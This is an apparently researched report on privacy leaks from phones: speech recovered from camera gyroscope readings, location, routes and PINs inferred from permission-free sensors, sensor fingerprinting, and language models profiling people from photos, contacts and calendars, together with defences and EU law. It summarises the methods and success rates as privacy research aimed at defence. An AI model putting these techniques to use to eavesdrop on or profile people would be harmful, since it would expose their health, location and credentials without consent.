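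Ji and colleagues measured how much speech software could recover on the six fastest phones. Each phone played 816 passages from audiobooks, read by 16 people, through its own loudspeaker. Word accuracy was 100% minus the rate of wrong, missing and extra words. It averaged 52.1%, and ranged from 45.0% on the weakest phone to 61.8% on the best. The average changed a good deal with the conditions:

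| Volume | Position of the phone | Readings per second | Average word accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | On a table | 800–1,000 | 52.1% |
| 100% | In the hand | 800–1,000 | 45.7% |
| 80% | On a table | 800–1,000 | 34.7% |
| 60% | On a table | 800–1,000 | 19.2% |
| 100% | On a table | 400–499 | 32.4% |
| 100% | On a table | 160–200 | 2.3% |

For the last two rows, the researchers reduced the number of readings in their existing recordings. The phones, voices and volume stayed the same, so the drop from 52.1% to 2.3% comes from the lower sampling rate, and it leaves practically no transcript. Google's limit therefore works against free-form speech, but it did not cover one interface.

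A word error rate of about 50% can still leave a readable sentence. In one example from the study, "ill be glad to try sir he replied" became "i ll be glad to sty sir she replied". That counts as four errors in an eight-word sentence, but a reader can easily guess most of the original.

Accuracy was below average for the words that carry the meaning. The software got 68.1% of short function words, such as articles and prepositions, exactly right, but only 39.9% of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. An eavesdropper would usually care more about the second group, which includes names and places.

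Ji and colleagues recovered some of the missing words by giving a language model the garbled transcripts, without the sensor data, and asking it to turn each into a coherent sentence. Average word accuracy rose from 52.1% to 60.1%, and accuracy on nouns and other content words rose from 39.9% to 53.2%. A system with a better knowledge of English could therefore recover more speech from the same sensor data. However, about 7% of the content words that had been right were wrong after the model's corrections.

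### When the method works

The method works only for sound from the phone's own loudspeaker. Earphones protect a caller's voice, and people talking in the room barely shake the phone, as Anand and Saxena had found. Accuracy also depends on volume. At 60% volume, it stayed above 30% on two of the six phones but fell below 20% on the other four.

An app also needs the rear camera open while the speech plays. That might happen when someone shows a document during an online meeting or takes pictures during a speakerphone call. Android displays an indicator whenever the camera is in use, but most people would expect to see it in those situations.

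A video meeting app already has the meeting's audio, so it would learn little from the gyroscope. The readings would matter more to someone with no right to the audio, such as another company whose background-blurring software is built into the app. A user who allows the camera for a meeting may not know that this company's code is running.

The tests used clear audiobook readings, most of them played at full volume. Real calls have interruptions and poor connections, which would probably lower the scores. Only six of the 50 phones delivered the highest rates. The table's 32.4% for the 20 phones in the middle group is an estimate based on recordings from those six faster phones.

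Unfamiliar phones used to be another obstacle, because each model vibrates in its own way and software trained on one does worse on others. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the *I Spy You* method, whose software is not public, and trained it on about 24 hours of recordings from a single phone. It averaged 36.6% on that phone and 25.9% on the other five. Their own system reached its 52.1% without any training recordings from real phones.

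The comparison may somewhat understate the older method's performance, since Zhang, Liu and Gowda reported much higher scores with their own version on other phones. But the new system's result on six phones not used in its training holds whichever version it is compared with. An eavesdropper would no longer need to obtain the same phone model first, a requirement that had helped protect phone owners.

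### Closing the gap

Ji and colleagues reported the problem to the affected manufacturers. They recommend that Android stop passing these gyroscope readings to outside apps and keep them inside the camera system, where they help steady the picture. If an app needs motion data from the camera, they want that data to follow the same rules as data from the ordinary sensors, including the cap, the special permission and the switches.

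Android can't simply reduce the rate of readings before passing them to an app, because manufacturers pack them in their own formats, which the general part of the system can't interpret. Removing the readings by default would be more reliable. Android would also have to control the rate for each app separately. Otherwise, opening the camera in one app would still speed up the sensor for others.

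A phone can steady its pictures without giving apps this data, as iOS does. According to Ji and colleagues, iOS does not share the camera's gyroscope readings with apps and limits apps to 100 ordinary readings a second. Since version 10, iOS has also required apps to give a reason for requesting motion data, as Anand and colleagues note.

Fixes like these come only after someone has found the route. Google had recognised that motion sensors could reveal speech, chosen an effective limit and linked it to the microphone switch, but the camera was still sending out the same readings up to five times as fast.

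## Inferring location, typing and identity from sensors that need no permission

Android limits how often apps can read the motion sensors, which makes free-form speech hard to recover. But a turning car or a thumb crossing a keypad moves far more slowly than a voice vibrates, and researchers have inferred both movements from readings taken at much lower rates. They have also used sensors that have little to do with sound, such as the magnetometer (the phone's compass), the light sensor and the meter that tracks power use.

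An app might learn what type of place someone is in (such as a gym), the route they took to get there, or their exact coordinates. The methods below locate people less precisely than GPS does, but they can reveal a good deal about the type of place or the route.

### The type of place

Steel frames, wiring and passing trains distort the Earth's magnetic field, so a phone's magnetometer gives different readings in a railway station than in a park. An app can take these readings on Android or iOS without asking the user for permission. *MarcoPolo* (Perez, Mehrotra and Musolesi, 2026) used them to infer what type of place a phone was in. Volunteers carried phones around stations, bridges, coffee shops, laundromats, gyms and other everyday places for ten minutes at a time while an app recorded one reading a second.

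The software named the right type of place 40.5% of the time at places that were not in its training data, and 39.5% of the time with phones that were not in its training data. The baseline for these figures is unclear because the paper describes its data in two ways. The abstract lists six phones, 66 places and six types of place, so a random guess would be right 16.7% of the time. The main text lists five phones, 110 places and ten types, which lowers the baseline to 10%. The 40.5% figure probably fits the second description, because another method scored 9% on the same test, which is about what guessing would achieve with ten types but well below it with six.

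The software was always right when it had trained on the same phone in the same place. However, the training and test data came from different minutes of a single ten-minute recording, so it may just have recognised the recording.

The software is only 40% accurate, so it is wrong about most visits, and when it correctly identifies a gym, it doesn't identify which one. Unlike earlier magnetic methods, it doesn't require anyone to survey the place first. Those methods could locate a phone to within a couple of metres in a corridor, but only after someone had measured the magnetic field there every 60 centimetres.

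Perez and colleagues also see a privacy-protecting use for the method. A service that only needs to confirm that a customer is in a certain type of place could check the magnetic field without learning the address. The magnetometer would then reveal less than GPS, but when someone has refused an app the location permission, it reveals information they meant to withhold.

### Routes and power use

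A phone's radio needs more power where the signal is weak, up to 50% more in one set of measurements. Signal strength follows a fairly stable pattern along a road, so a phone's power use during a drive depends partly on the route. In *PowerSpy*, Michalevsky, Schulman and colleagues (2015) tested how much power use reveals about the route. At the time, any Android app could read the phone's total power use without permission, and more than a hundred apps in Google's store did, mostly to monitor the battery.

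| Task | Recorded in advance | Result | Chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which of 8 routes | Ten drives on each route | 85% | 13% |
| Which of 29 routes | One drive on each route | 40% | 3% |
| Position on a known 19 km route | Ten drives on the route | Within 1 km about 80% of the time | About 10% |
| Last road of an unfamiliar route, best phone | Every road in the area | 65% | 33% |
| Last road of an unfamiliar route, worst phone | Every road in the area | 33% | 20% |

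The paper gives no baseline for the task in the third row, so the 10% there is the approximate chance that a random point on the route would fall within a kilometre of the true one. The last two rows come from a small area of Haifa with 35 road segments, each about 400 metres long, and the software was given the starting point of each drive. Michalevsky and colleagues also report higher scores for this task, up to 80%, but a result counts as correct in those scores if either of two estimates was right, while the random baseline allows only one guess.

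The method works only if the phone is moving and somebody has already driven the same roads, preferably with the same model of phone. It would therefore work best against people with a routine, such as a commuter who chooses between three ways home.

Coarser power readings would not have stopped this inference, because the researchers had already smoothed the data for the route test and kept only one reading in ten. They suggested that Android treat power use as a rough indicator of location and require the location permission to read it, as it already did for the identifiers of phone masts. They also suggested letting apps read only the processors' power use, which would leave out the radio but still help developers find wasteful code.

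In 2016, Narain, Vo-Huu and colleagues described a method that didn't require driving the roads first, in *Inferring User Routes and Locations using Zero-Permission Mobile Sensors*. A gyroscope registers how sharply a car turns and how the road bends, and a public map shows the same features for every street. Their software compared the gyroscope readings with the map, supplemented by accelerometer and magnetometer data, and produced a ranked list of possible routes.

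Four drivers covered about 980 km in two Massachusetts cities. The software's first choice was exactly right for 13% of drives in Boston and 38% in Waltham, which is much smaller. The true route was among its top ten for 30% of drives in Boston and 60% in Waltham. A random guess would almost never succeed, because even a small city has billions of possible routes.

The method required knowing the city, which an app can often tell from the phone's internet address. The phone also had to stay in one position in the car, and each drive included at least three turns. In simulations of eleven cities with moderate traffic, the true route was among the top ten guesses more than half the time everywhere except Atlanta, Berlin and Manhattan. Manhattan's parallel streets and right-angled corners produce similar gyroscope readings on many routes, so drivers there are somewhat harder to track than drivers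 in a town with winding roads.

Narain and colleagues point out that someone who collected these lists of ten routes over several days could narrow them down to a daily commute. The two ends of a commute are usually a home and a workplace, so an app could roughly locate both without receiving any coordinates.

### PINs

A phone tilts slightly when its owner taps a key, and the tilt depends partly on where the key is. Several groups have tried to recover PINs from this movement. *Practicality of Accelerometer Side Channels* (Aviv, Sapp and colleagues, 2012) used the accelerometer alone. *PIN Skimming* (Spreitzer, 2014) used the light sensor, whose readings change as the phone tilts under a lamp or window. *Stealing PINs via Mobile Sensors* (Mehrnezhad, Toreini and colleagues, 2016) took motion readings through a web page. *There Goes Your PIN* (Berend, Bhasin and Jungk, 2019) combined several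 sensors, and an announcement of the work, *Study finds that hackers could guess your phone PIN* (2017), lists six, including the barometer.

| Study | Possible PINs | Guesses | Success | Chance | People in the training data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aviv and colleagues | 50 | 5 | 43% | 10% | The person tested |
| Spreitzer | 50 | 10 | About 80% | 20% | The person tested, in the same lighting |
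| Mehrnezhad and colleagues | 50 | 1 | 74% | 2% | Ten people, including those tested |
| Mehrnezhad and colleagues | 50 | 3 | 94% | 6% | Ten people, including those tested |
| Berend and colleagues | 10,000 | 20 | Up to 83.7% | 0.2% | The person tested |

Identifying a PIN from a set of 50 is much easier than identifying one from the 10,000 that a four-digit keypad allows. Mehrnezhad and colleagues defend the smaller set because people choose predictable PINs, and cite an estimate that 20 popular ones, such as 1234, account for about 27% of the PINs people choose. But the 50 PINs in their test were random, with each digit appearing about equally often, so the test does not show how well the software would identify popular PINs.

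They also estimated the software's accuracy across all 10,000 four-digit PINs by having it identify each digit separately. With three guesses per digit, it included the right one 92% of the time. Three options for each of four digits make 81 possible PINs, and the right PIN would be among them about 72% of the time, compared with 0.8% by chance. With one guess per digit, the software was right 71% of the time, so it would get the whole PIN on the first attempt about 25% of the time. Both estimates assume that errors on different digits are independent.

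The last column of the table shows why these scores are limited evidence of how well the methods work on strangers. Mehrnezhad and colleagues describe their main test as user-independent because one trained system served everybody, but the training and test data came from the same ten people, all using the same model of phone. Berend and colleagues tested people who were not in the training data and recovered some PINs, but with a low success rate. Conditions also matter, since the success rate in the accelerometer study dropped from 43% to 20% when people were walking.

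A stolen PIN also has limited value by itself. Spreitzer notes that the thief would still need the phone, unless the owner uses the same PIN for something else, such as a bank card.

Web pages received sensor readings at a third to a fifth of the rate apps did, but 74% of first guesses were still right. In 2016, some browsers let a page keep reading the motion sensors after the user locked the screen. Mehrnezhad and colleagues left a page open on a locked phone lying on a desk and called the phone four times. The page's readings showed when each call started and ended, matching the phone's call history.

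Few people would expect a phone's motion sensors to reveal a PIN. The same researchers asked 60 people about 25 kinds of phone sensor, and many didn't know what the accelerometer or gyroscope did. Participants worried less about such sensors revealing a PIN than about the camera or microphone doing so. A permission prompt for the gyroscope might help less than one for the camera, because many people would have little idea what they were allowing.

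Other defences do not rely on the user's judgement. *Two Novel Defences against Motion-Based Keystroke Inference Attacks* (2014) proposes less precise sensor readings and a keyboard that changes its layout at random, so that a tap in the top left corner no longer means "1". According to the paper, both measures significantly reduced the accuracy of the guesses and had a negligible effect on apps that legitimately need the sensors. A random layout does make PINs harder to enter for people who remember them as thumb movements.

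### Recognising a phone by its sensors

Sensor data can also identify the phone itself, so a company can recognise the same phone in different apps and combine the data from each. This device fingerprint does not reveal the owner's name, but it can link an email address from one app to a month of motion data from another.

By 2014, researchers had shown that software could tell phones apart by small flaws in their accelerometers and other sensors, or by the sound of their loudspeakers, as Michalevsky and colleagues note in their review of earlier work.

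Manufacturers correct for some of these flaws by measuring a sensor's errors at the factory and storing corrections in the phone, which applies them to every reading. The corrections differ from phone to phone, so they can identify a phone too. Zhang, Beresford and Sheret showed this in *SensorID* (2019) and called it calibration fingerprinting. Apps can't access the stored corrections, but the researchers could work them out from less than a second of sensor readings. They estimated that the iPhone 6S fingerprint contained 67 bits of information. About 33 bits would be enough to give everyone on Earth a different number. Resetting the phone doesn't change the fingerprint, because the corrections stay the same.

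Apple responded in iOS 12.2, released in 2019, by adding random noise to the sensor readings and stopping web pages in Safari from reading the motion sensors by default. Noise works well against calibration fingerprinting because the fingerprint depends on exact values, which a little noise can hide without disrupting a game or a step counter. Route inference is harder to prevent this way because it depends on broad patterns that survive even heavy smoothing.

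### Altering the data before an app receives it

An operating system could also change the readings more selectively, so that an app gets what it needs and little else. For example, a fitness app has to know whether its user is walking or jogging, but the same readings also reveal the user's gender, which the app doesn't need, because men and women tend to move differently.

*Protecting Activity Sensing Data Privacy Using Hierarchical Information Dissociation* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes Hippo, a system built to separate information about a person's activity from information about their identity. It would sit between the phone's sensors and its apps. Hippo adds random noise to a short stretch of readings, then removes it with a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators. The rebuilt readings keep the pattern of the activity but lose much of what distinguishes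 one person from another. Users can also choose coarser versions that keep less detail about the activity.

The researchers tested Hippo on recordings of people walking, jogging and using stairs. They measured how often software could still identify the activity and the person's gender:

| Data given to the software | Activity correct | Gender correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original readings | 96.7% | 92.3% |
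| Readings with random noise | 83.7% | 79.4% |
| ObscureNet, an earlier method | 92.9% | 81.6% |
| Anonymization autoencoder, an earlier method | 92.4% | 55.7% |
| Hippo, most detailed version | 94.8% | 52.8% |
| Hippo, next version | 84.6% | 52.7% |
| Hippo, coarsest version | 54.4% | 52.5% |

Hippo's most detailed version brings the accuracy of gender guesses close to chance and lowers the accuracy of activity recognition by about two percentage points. Adding random noise hides gender much less well and lowers activity accuracy much more. Hippo's coarser versions lower activity accuracy a lot and hide gender no better than the most detailed one, so they make sense only for someone who wants to conceal the activity itself.

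ObscureNet shows why a defense should aim for 50% accuracy when an attribute has two possible values. It lowered the accuracy of gender guesses to about 20%, but anyone who knows the guesses are usually wrong can reverse them and be right about 80% of the time. The table gives the reversed figure.

Hippo can also try to hide a particular activity, though less selectively. In a test with a step counter, the goal was to conceal that a person was making a call while walking. On Hippo's second most detailed version, recognition of the call fell from 92.8% to 78.4%, but recognition of ordinary walking fell by about as much, from 98.3% to 83.5%. The step counter still worked, with an error below 5% over as many as 1,000 steps.

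Such a system would be hard to run on a phone. Hippo took 0.61 seconds to rebuild one second of readings, even on a server with a powerful graphics card. Wang and colleagues suggest that a trusted nearby server could do the work instead, but the phone would then have to send it the unaltered readings.

Most earlier methods protect only attributes chosen in advance. To hide gender, for example, their designers typically train one model to predict it and another to alter the data until the predictions fail. This requires recordings labelled by gender, and hiding age as well would require age labels. Hippo needs no labels for private attributes because it is designed to discard everything except the activity.

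The evidence for it so far covers only the attributes the researchers measured, which were gender and a handful of activities. They did not test whether the rebuilt readings would reveal a PIN or a route, and they leave a formal proof of protection to future work. A car's turns are also movements, so a system designed to preserve movement might preserve the route too.

A list of sensors to protect has the same weakness as a list of attributes, because a source that looks harmless when the list is written may later be found to leak information. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that language-model agents can now discover previously unknown side channels in a phone's operating system.

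## What a language model infers from a phone's photos, contacts, calendar and location

People know when they share their photos, contacts, calendar and location, because all of these sit behind permission prompts, but they may have little idea what a language model can conclude from them. In a study published in September 2026, Radway and colleagues gave 465 people an app called PRIVA-SEE, which asked for ordinary permissions and then showed each person five statements that language models had inferred about them. Participants rated about half of the statements accurate, and many said they would share less.

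### How PRIVA-SEE worked

PRIVA-SEE requested access to photos, contacts, the calendar, location and, on iPhones, reminders. Facebook and Instagram list photos, contacts, calendar and location among the data their Android apps collect, so these requests were not unusual. Participants had to grant access to at least 10 photos and 30 contacts but could withhold the rest.

The app uploaded up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar entries and reminders, ten photos and the phone's current location, but not its past locations. The app looked for photos that were likely to be revealing, such as screenshots, rather than choosing them at random.

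One of Meta's Llama models analysed the text and another analysed the pictures. Both are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computer. The models drafted inferences from each type of data separately, on subjects such as politics, relationships and medical diagnoses. A second step picked the five that seemed most sensitive, specific and likely to be right. The whole process took less than three minutes on average.

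Radway and colleagues recruited adults in the United States through Prolific and paid them $15 each. Participants rated each statement's accuracy and their comfort with it on five-point scales, and explained their answers. They then did the same for the model's account of how it had reached each statement.

### What the models concluded

With five statements for each participant, the study produced 2,325 in all. These are some of the topics:

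| Topic | Share of statements |
| --- | --- |
| Location | 24.7% |
| Activities | 17.6% |
| Financial status | 17.4% |
| Relationships | 11.3% |
| Medical conditions | 8.5% |
| Religion | 4.5% |
| Mental health | 2.6% |
| Politics | 2.4% |
| Sexual orientation | 1.4% |
| Reproductive health | 0.3% |

One statement can cover several topics, so the shares overlap and the three health topics together account for at most 11.4% of the statements. The table covers the statements PRIVA-SEE displayed, which are a poor guide to what a typical phone contains because the second step favoured sensitive drafts.

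One participant's calendar marked two months on the medicine Concerta, and the model concluded that the participant had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Another participant's contacts included a rheumatoid centre, and the model inferred that they or someone close to them had a condition related to rheumatoid arthritis. The model also inferred from location that a participant belonged to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, because many people in the area did. The participants rated all three statements accurate.

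Some of the other statements needed hardly any inference. Repeated calendar entries for a psychiatrist show that somebody is seeing one. PRIVA-SEE also extracted a car insurance policy number from a photo of the insurance card. The permission nominally covers facts like these, even if the owner has forgotten they are there. The rheumatoid arthritis statement goes beyond that scope, since an address book isn't a medical record. Radway and colleagues count both kinds as inferences, so their accuracy figures don't show how well the models did on the harder kind.

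Many of the statements involved people who had never installed the app. Of all the statements, 23.9% were about "you or someone close to you", and 9.6% concerned family or other relationships. An ultrasound appointment in one participant's calendar revealed a sister-in-law's pregnancy. The model inferred from the name of a paediatric genetics clinic in another participant's contacts that the participant or someone close to them had a child with a genetic condition.

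Location appeared most often in the models' explanations (36.3%) and photos least often (15.1%), but the app sent only ten photos, so this is weak evidence about photos in general. Statements were most often accurate when their explanations included telephone area codes (62.3%) or calendar entries and reminders (59.3%).

However, a model's explanation does not reliably show how it reached its answer. For a statement about an overdue electricity bill, the model cited a photo of the account and the participant's browser history, which PRIVA-SEE did not collect. The participant still rated the statement accurate.

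### Accuracy and errors

Participants rated 48.8% of the statements accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate, 13.1% somewhat inaccurate and 17.8% extremely inaccurate. They had no view either way on the remaining 3.6%. On average, a participant saw two or three accurate statements out of five, and one or two that were at least somewhat inaccurate.

The researchers sorted the participants' comments on what had gone wrong, in both the statements and the explanations:

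| Cause | Share of errors | One participant's correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong assumption about income | 33.3% | My income is more middle class |
| Wrong date or time | 18.7% | I was involved but no longer am |
| Right fact, wrong person | 11.9% | My husband has that income, and I don't |
| Reliance on an incorrect fact | 10.3% | The address is in the city, not the suburbs |
| Wrong assumption about age, race or gender | 8.6% | I am slightly younger than that |
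| Misread name or abbreviation | 4.5% | That is the name of a test, not a relationship |

Many of the income errors came from assuming that people earn about as much as their neighbours. The sample probably made this worse, because 28.7% of participants earned less than $25,000 a year, compared with 8.2% of the US population by the researchers' figures.

Some of these mistakes may matter less to an advertiser than to the person described. The model concluded from photos of a person with a horse that the participant had a personal connection to a horse, but the rider was the participant's daughter. A company selling riding boots could still use that conclusion. One participant whose income the model had overestimated wrote "I am so broke" and did not want the tax authorities or a burglar to think otherwise.

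### How much the accuracy figure shows

The 48.8% figure has no baseline for comparison, such as guesses made without the phone's data. One statement described its subject as a suburban homeowner with a moderate to high income and probably dependents, which fits many Americans regardless of what is on their phones.

The phrase "or someone close to you" makes a statement even easier to get right. In the fictitious town, "you have this private medical condition" would be true for 5% of residents. If each resident has 20 people close to them and the cases are independent, "you or someone close to you has this condition" would be true for about 66% (1 − 0.95²¹). A program that told everyone this without reading any data would score higher than PRIVA-SEE.

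Nobody could guess a policy number or the name of a medicine this way, so the study leaves little doubt that a model can infer specific, private facts through ordinary permissions. The study can't show how often the models do better than guessing. Researchers could test this by showing participants statements written about a stranger, with the names removed, and counting how many they call accurate.

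The score is also higher because PRIVA-SEE could leave out uncertain inferences and present only the five best drafts. A company that wants to know which of its users have diabetes needs an answer for every user, including those whose phones contain no hint of it. The 48.8% score gives little indication of how well a model would do at that.

Participants rated the statements themselves, and they are the best available judges of most facts about their own lives. But people readily accept vague descriptions of themselves, which psychologists call the Barnum effect, and some may have denied a true statement that embarrassed them. Participants may also have been unsure about statements about other people.

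Radway and colleagues compare their result with a 2019 study by Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, in which major data brokers were right 24.4% of the time about people's gender and age group. The two figures measure different things, because the brokers had to place people in set categories, while PRIVA-SEE could choose a different subject for each person. With two genders and, say, six age groups, a random guess would be right about 8% of the time, so the brokers may have done three times as well as chance. PRIVA-SEE's margin over chance is unknown. Participants gave their age and gender in the survey, so scoring the models on those two facts for everyone would have been a much fairer comparison.

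The researchers also argue that their figures are a lower bound on what companies could achieve. They used models released in 2024, without extra training for advertising, and limited the processing time so that participants wouldn't give up waiting. A large company could process an entire photo library with no such time limit.

This is convincing as a claim about how much a company could learn in total, but less so about the percentage. Better models should make fewer mistakes, but a company that wanted 50 statements about each person would have to include many that were less certain than the best five. There was also no baseline, so some of the 48.8% may not depend on the data.

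In one respect, the study probably understates the risk to someone who uses an agent. An agent can combine all the types of data, while the study's models drafted their inferences from one type at a time, although a few of the explanations cite two.

### The effect on willingness to share

Participants rated how comfortable they would be giving a social media app access to their photos, calendar, location and contacts, once before installing PRIVA-SEE and again after deleting it. Comfort fell for all four. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds that an average participant would rate their comfort above any given level fell by about 68% for photos, 56% for the calendar, 52% for location and 40% for contacts.

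Comfort with sharing contacts was already low, so it could not fall as far. The estimate for contacts is also the least reliable of the four, because its reported margin of error is about fifty times smaller than the others, which suggests a problem with the calculation.

At the end, 52% of participants said they would change how they handle permissions, and 28% said they wouldn't. Thirteen people said they had become more comfortable with sharing. The study had no control group, so some of the change may have come from spending half an hour on questions about privacy. Radway and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have exaggerated their concern because they thought the researchers wanted it. No one checked whether participants changed their phone settings.

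The drop was larger among people who had found their own statements uncomfortable, which is consistent with the statements having caused it. Participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate statements but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones.

### Whether people can foresee an inference

Consent normally requires some understanding of what you are agreeing to. In *Beyond PII* (personally identifiable information, such as names and phone numbers), Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can tell what a language model could infer from a short text. They showed 240 people in the United States four texts each, written in the style of online comments. A model could infer one of eight attributes from each text, including age, income and occupation. In one text, a remark about turning 30 mentioned driving people around, and the model inferred from this detail that the writer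 was a taxi driver.

Participants rated how likely it was that a model could infer each attribute. On average they recognised the right one in 48% of the texts, compared with 40% for random answers. 8% of participants recognised it in all four texts, and 14% in none. They recognised location most often, at 67%, and occupation least often, at 21%, which is well below chance.

Even the small lead over chance may overstate the participants' ability, because anyone who called every attribute likely would have scored 100%. Participants averaged 0.58 out of 1 on a second score, which also gave credit for ruling out the wrong attributes. The paper compares this with 0.40 for random answers, but answering "likely" every time, or "unlikely" every time, would have scored 0.50.

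Participants' scores were unrelated to how often they used chatbots, so experience didn't seem to help. Once participants had learned which attribute the model could infer, the researchers asked them to rewrite the text to prevent the inference. Only 28% of their rewrites worked, compared with 50% of ChatGPT's when it was given a simple instruction. People usually reworded the text but left the clue in place. One participant trying to hide an education level cut a word about careers but kept "MBA".

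The texts were synthetic and described nobody in the study, so participants had little personal reason to care. But they knew they were looking for privacy risks, which should have made them more alert than someone tapping through an app's setup screens.

Answering a permission prompt is harder than the judgement in this test. Participants in the study had one short text in front of them, while a person deciding whether to share a calendar would have to recall thousands of entries and anticipate those they will add later.

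### When people accept an inference

People don't necessarily object to inferences they failed to foresee. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a large language model (LLM) could infer from their own chat histories. The researchers defined an inference more strictly than Radway and colleagues did, as a conclusion that goes beyond the facts a person has stated. Each participant rated about twelve inferences. Participants chose half of them, and the software selected the other half from the remaining inferences, taking those it had scored as most sensitive.

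Average comfort across the 215 ratings was 4.0 out of 5, and participants reported far more interest than distress, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, averaging 1.74, for inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. It averaged 3.17 for those they found intrusive but unsurprising. There were only 12 inferences in that last group, but the gap suggests that people mind an intrusive inference less if they expect it.

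Comfort also depended on who would use the inference and for what:

| Recipient and use | All inferences | About relationships | About interests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The AI platform, to improve conversations | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers, to choose ads | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Outside tools, to take actions for the person | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

The last row is the closest to an agent that calls other companies' services, and it has the lowest scores. But the survey paired each recipient with only one use, so we can't tell whether people were reacting to the recipient or the use. About half of the participants also found the idea of action-taking tools too abstract to distinguish from advertising. The study had 18 participants, most of whom knew AI well, so it is better evidence of the kinds of distinctions people make than of how common each view is.

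Here too, participants were uncomfortable with inaccurate inferences (22) as well as accurate ones (15). Some of the mistakes came from material that wasn't about the user. One person had pasted in a job advertisement, and the software treated a detail in it as a fact about them. An agent that reads a whole inbox will find a lot of text like this. Users could correct such mistakes only if the agent's maker lets them see what the agent has inferred.

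### Asking for consent to conclusions

Radway and colleagues want permission prompts to state the consequences of sharing as well as the benefits. Developers write the reasons that iPhone prompts already display, and they naturally stress what the user will gain. The phone's operating system could add, for example, that an app with location access can probably infer where its user lives and works.

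A warning like this would be easy to add and would cover well-known inferences, but the study didn't test one. Its participants became more cautious after reading five statements about their own lives, which is a much stronger experience than reading a general warning. A warning that photos can reveal someone's health and finances would also apply to almost every app that asks for photos, so it wouldn't help anyone choose between apps.

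The researchers also propose previews, which are closer to what they tested. Before a person decides whether to grant access, the phone would run a model on their data and show them what it inferred, ideally without sending anything to a server. The preview would be specific to that person and would make some inferences less surprising.

A preview could also give false reassurance. PRIVA-SEE ran on eight powerful graphics processors, and a model small enough for a phone would probably miss things that a company's model could find. A preview also can't cover photos taken after it runs. Radway and colleagues suggest that phones keep checking new data and alert the owner to sensitive items, such as a photo of a medical bill, so the owner can move them to a hidden album. Checking items one at a time would still miss conclusions that depend on many of them.

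Their third idea is to ask for consent twice, once for the data and once for inferring sensitive traits from it. Someone could then let an agent read a calendar to find a free evening without also agreeing to a health profile. The ratings Monteiro and colleagues collected suggest that many people would use this distinction. But the phone couldn't enforce the second answer, so people would have to rely on the law or outside audits to hold the developer to it.

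A complete ban on sensitive inferences would also interfere with useful work. An agent that has to reschedule a meeting around chemotherapy needs to understand that the treatment matters more than the meeting. Monteiro and colleagues suggest separate controls for making an inference, keeping it and passing it on. For an agent, controls on keeping and passing on inferences look more practical. The agent could use its inference about the treatment to move the meeting, then discard the inference and tell the other people only the new time.

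Radway and colleagues also want model developers to prohibit invasive profiling in their terms of use. Google's rules, for instance, require any legally necessary consent for handling personal data, but an app like PRIVA-SEE already has consent to read the data. A ban would have some force when the app sends its requests to a model on Google's servers, but it would be much harder to enforce against someone running a downloaded model on their own machines, as the researchers did.

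None of these proposals involves getting consent from the other people in the data. The participant whose calendar listed their pregnant sister-in-law's ultrasound appointment could agree to share it, but the sister-in-law would not be asked.

### Inferred traits in EU law

EU law already protects some inferred traits. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or sexual orientation, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. In August 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 that data revealing such a trait only indirectly can also count as sensitive. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that put declarations of interests online, including the names of people's partners. As O'Donoghue, Lawrence and Wilde-Detmering explain in *CJEU rules on interpretation of EU GDPR special categories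 of data*, the Court's reasoning covers traits that a reader can work out by comparison or deduction, as when a partner's name reveals sexual orientation. A leaked draft of a reform by the European Commission would have protected only data that "directly revealed" a trait, but the Commission dropped that change before publishing its proposal in November 2025, according to *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The 2022 ruling therefore still stands. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that member states agreed their position on the reform in October 2026 and that the European Parliament should settle its own in February 2027, after which the two sides can start negotiating. The Commission has also proposed an exception for developing and operating AI. According to a working paper from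 the Council of the EU, it applies only where an organisation doesn't aim to process sensitive data but some remains. The exception might cover an agent that comes across a diagnosis while booking a flight, but not a company that asks a model to look for diagnoses, as PRIVA-SEE did.

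## What an agent infers by combining tools and searching the web

PRIVA-SEE's models mostly drew inferences from one type of phone data at a time. An agent working on a task usually reads several sources into the same conversation. If it can search the web, it can also add public information that no permission covers. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured both effects. Some gave agents records that look harmless separately but reveal something private together, and others had agents name the people behind anonymised interviews.

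### The right to a combined result

Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, states aggregation inference as a formal question. Someone has permission to read each of the resources d₁, d₂, … dⱼ, and an agent combines them with a function f to produce a result r:

f(d₁, d₂, …, dⱼ) → r

An access-control system has no rule for whether that person also has the right to r, because its rules cover resources that already exist, and r did not exist until the agent produced it. The system could allow r because it allowed access to everything the agent used to produce it, but that policy would also allow the 84% estimate in the fictitious town.

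Tallam gives three reasons why agents make this old problem harder. The function f is a neural network, and nobody has formally specified what it does. An agent may discover new resources as it works, so nobody can list d₁ to dⱼ in advance. And the person who receives r may not know which resources the agent used to produce it.

The usual kinds of access control don't normally limit what an agent may combine. Role-based systems attach permissions to jobs, attribute-based systems check properties of the user and the resource, and relationship-based systems follow links such as "owner of this file".

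In Tallam's main example, an analyst asks for a summary of liabilities that could change a company's valuation. One agent splits the job into searches of financial records, legal annexes and a review committee's memo, a second agent does the searching, and a third writes the summary. The searching agent can read the main collection of documents but not the committee's workspace. It also may not be allowed to combine some of the documents it can read. But if the summary leaves out the memo and the analyst isn't told, the analyst may mistake a partial answer for a complete one.

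Tallam wants organisations to be able to state which combinations of information a person may receive, and to enforce those rules before an agent delivers the result. Tallam considers the general problem unsolved. A list of forbidden combinations would soon get long, since 20 sources make 190 pairs and more than a million combinations of any size.

### A benchmark made of harmless fragments

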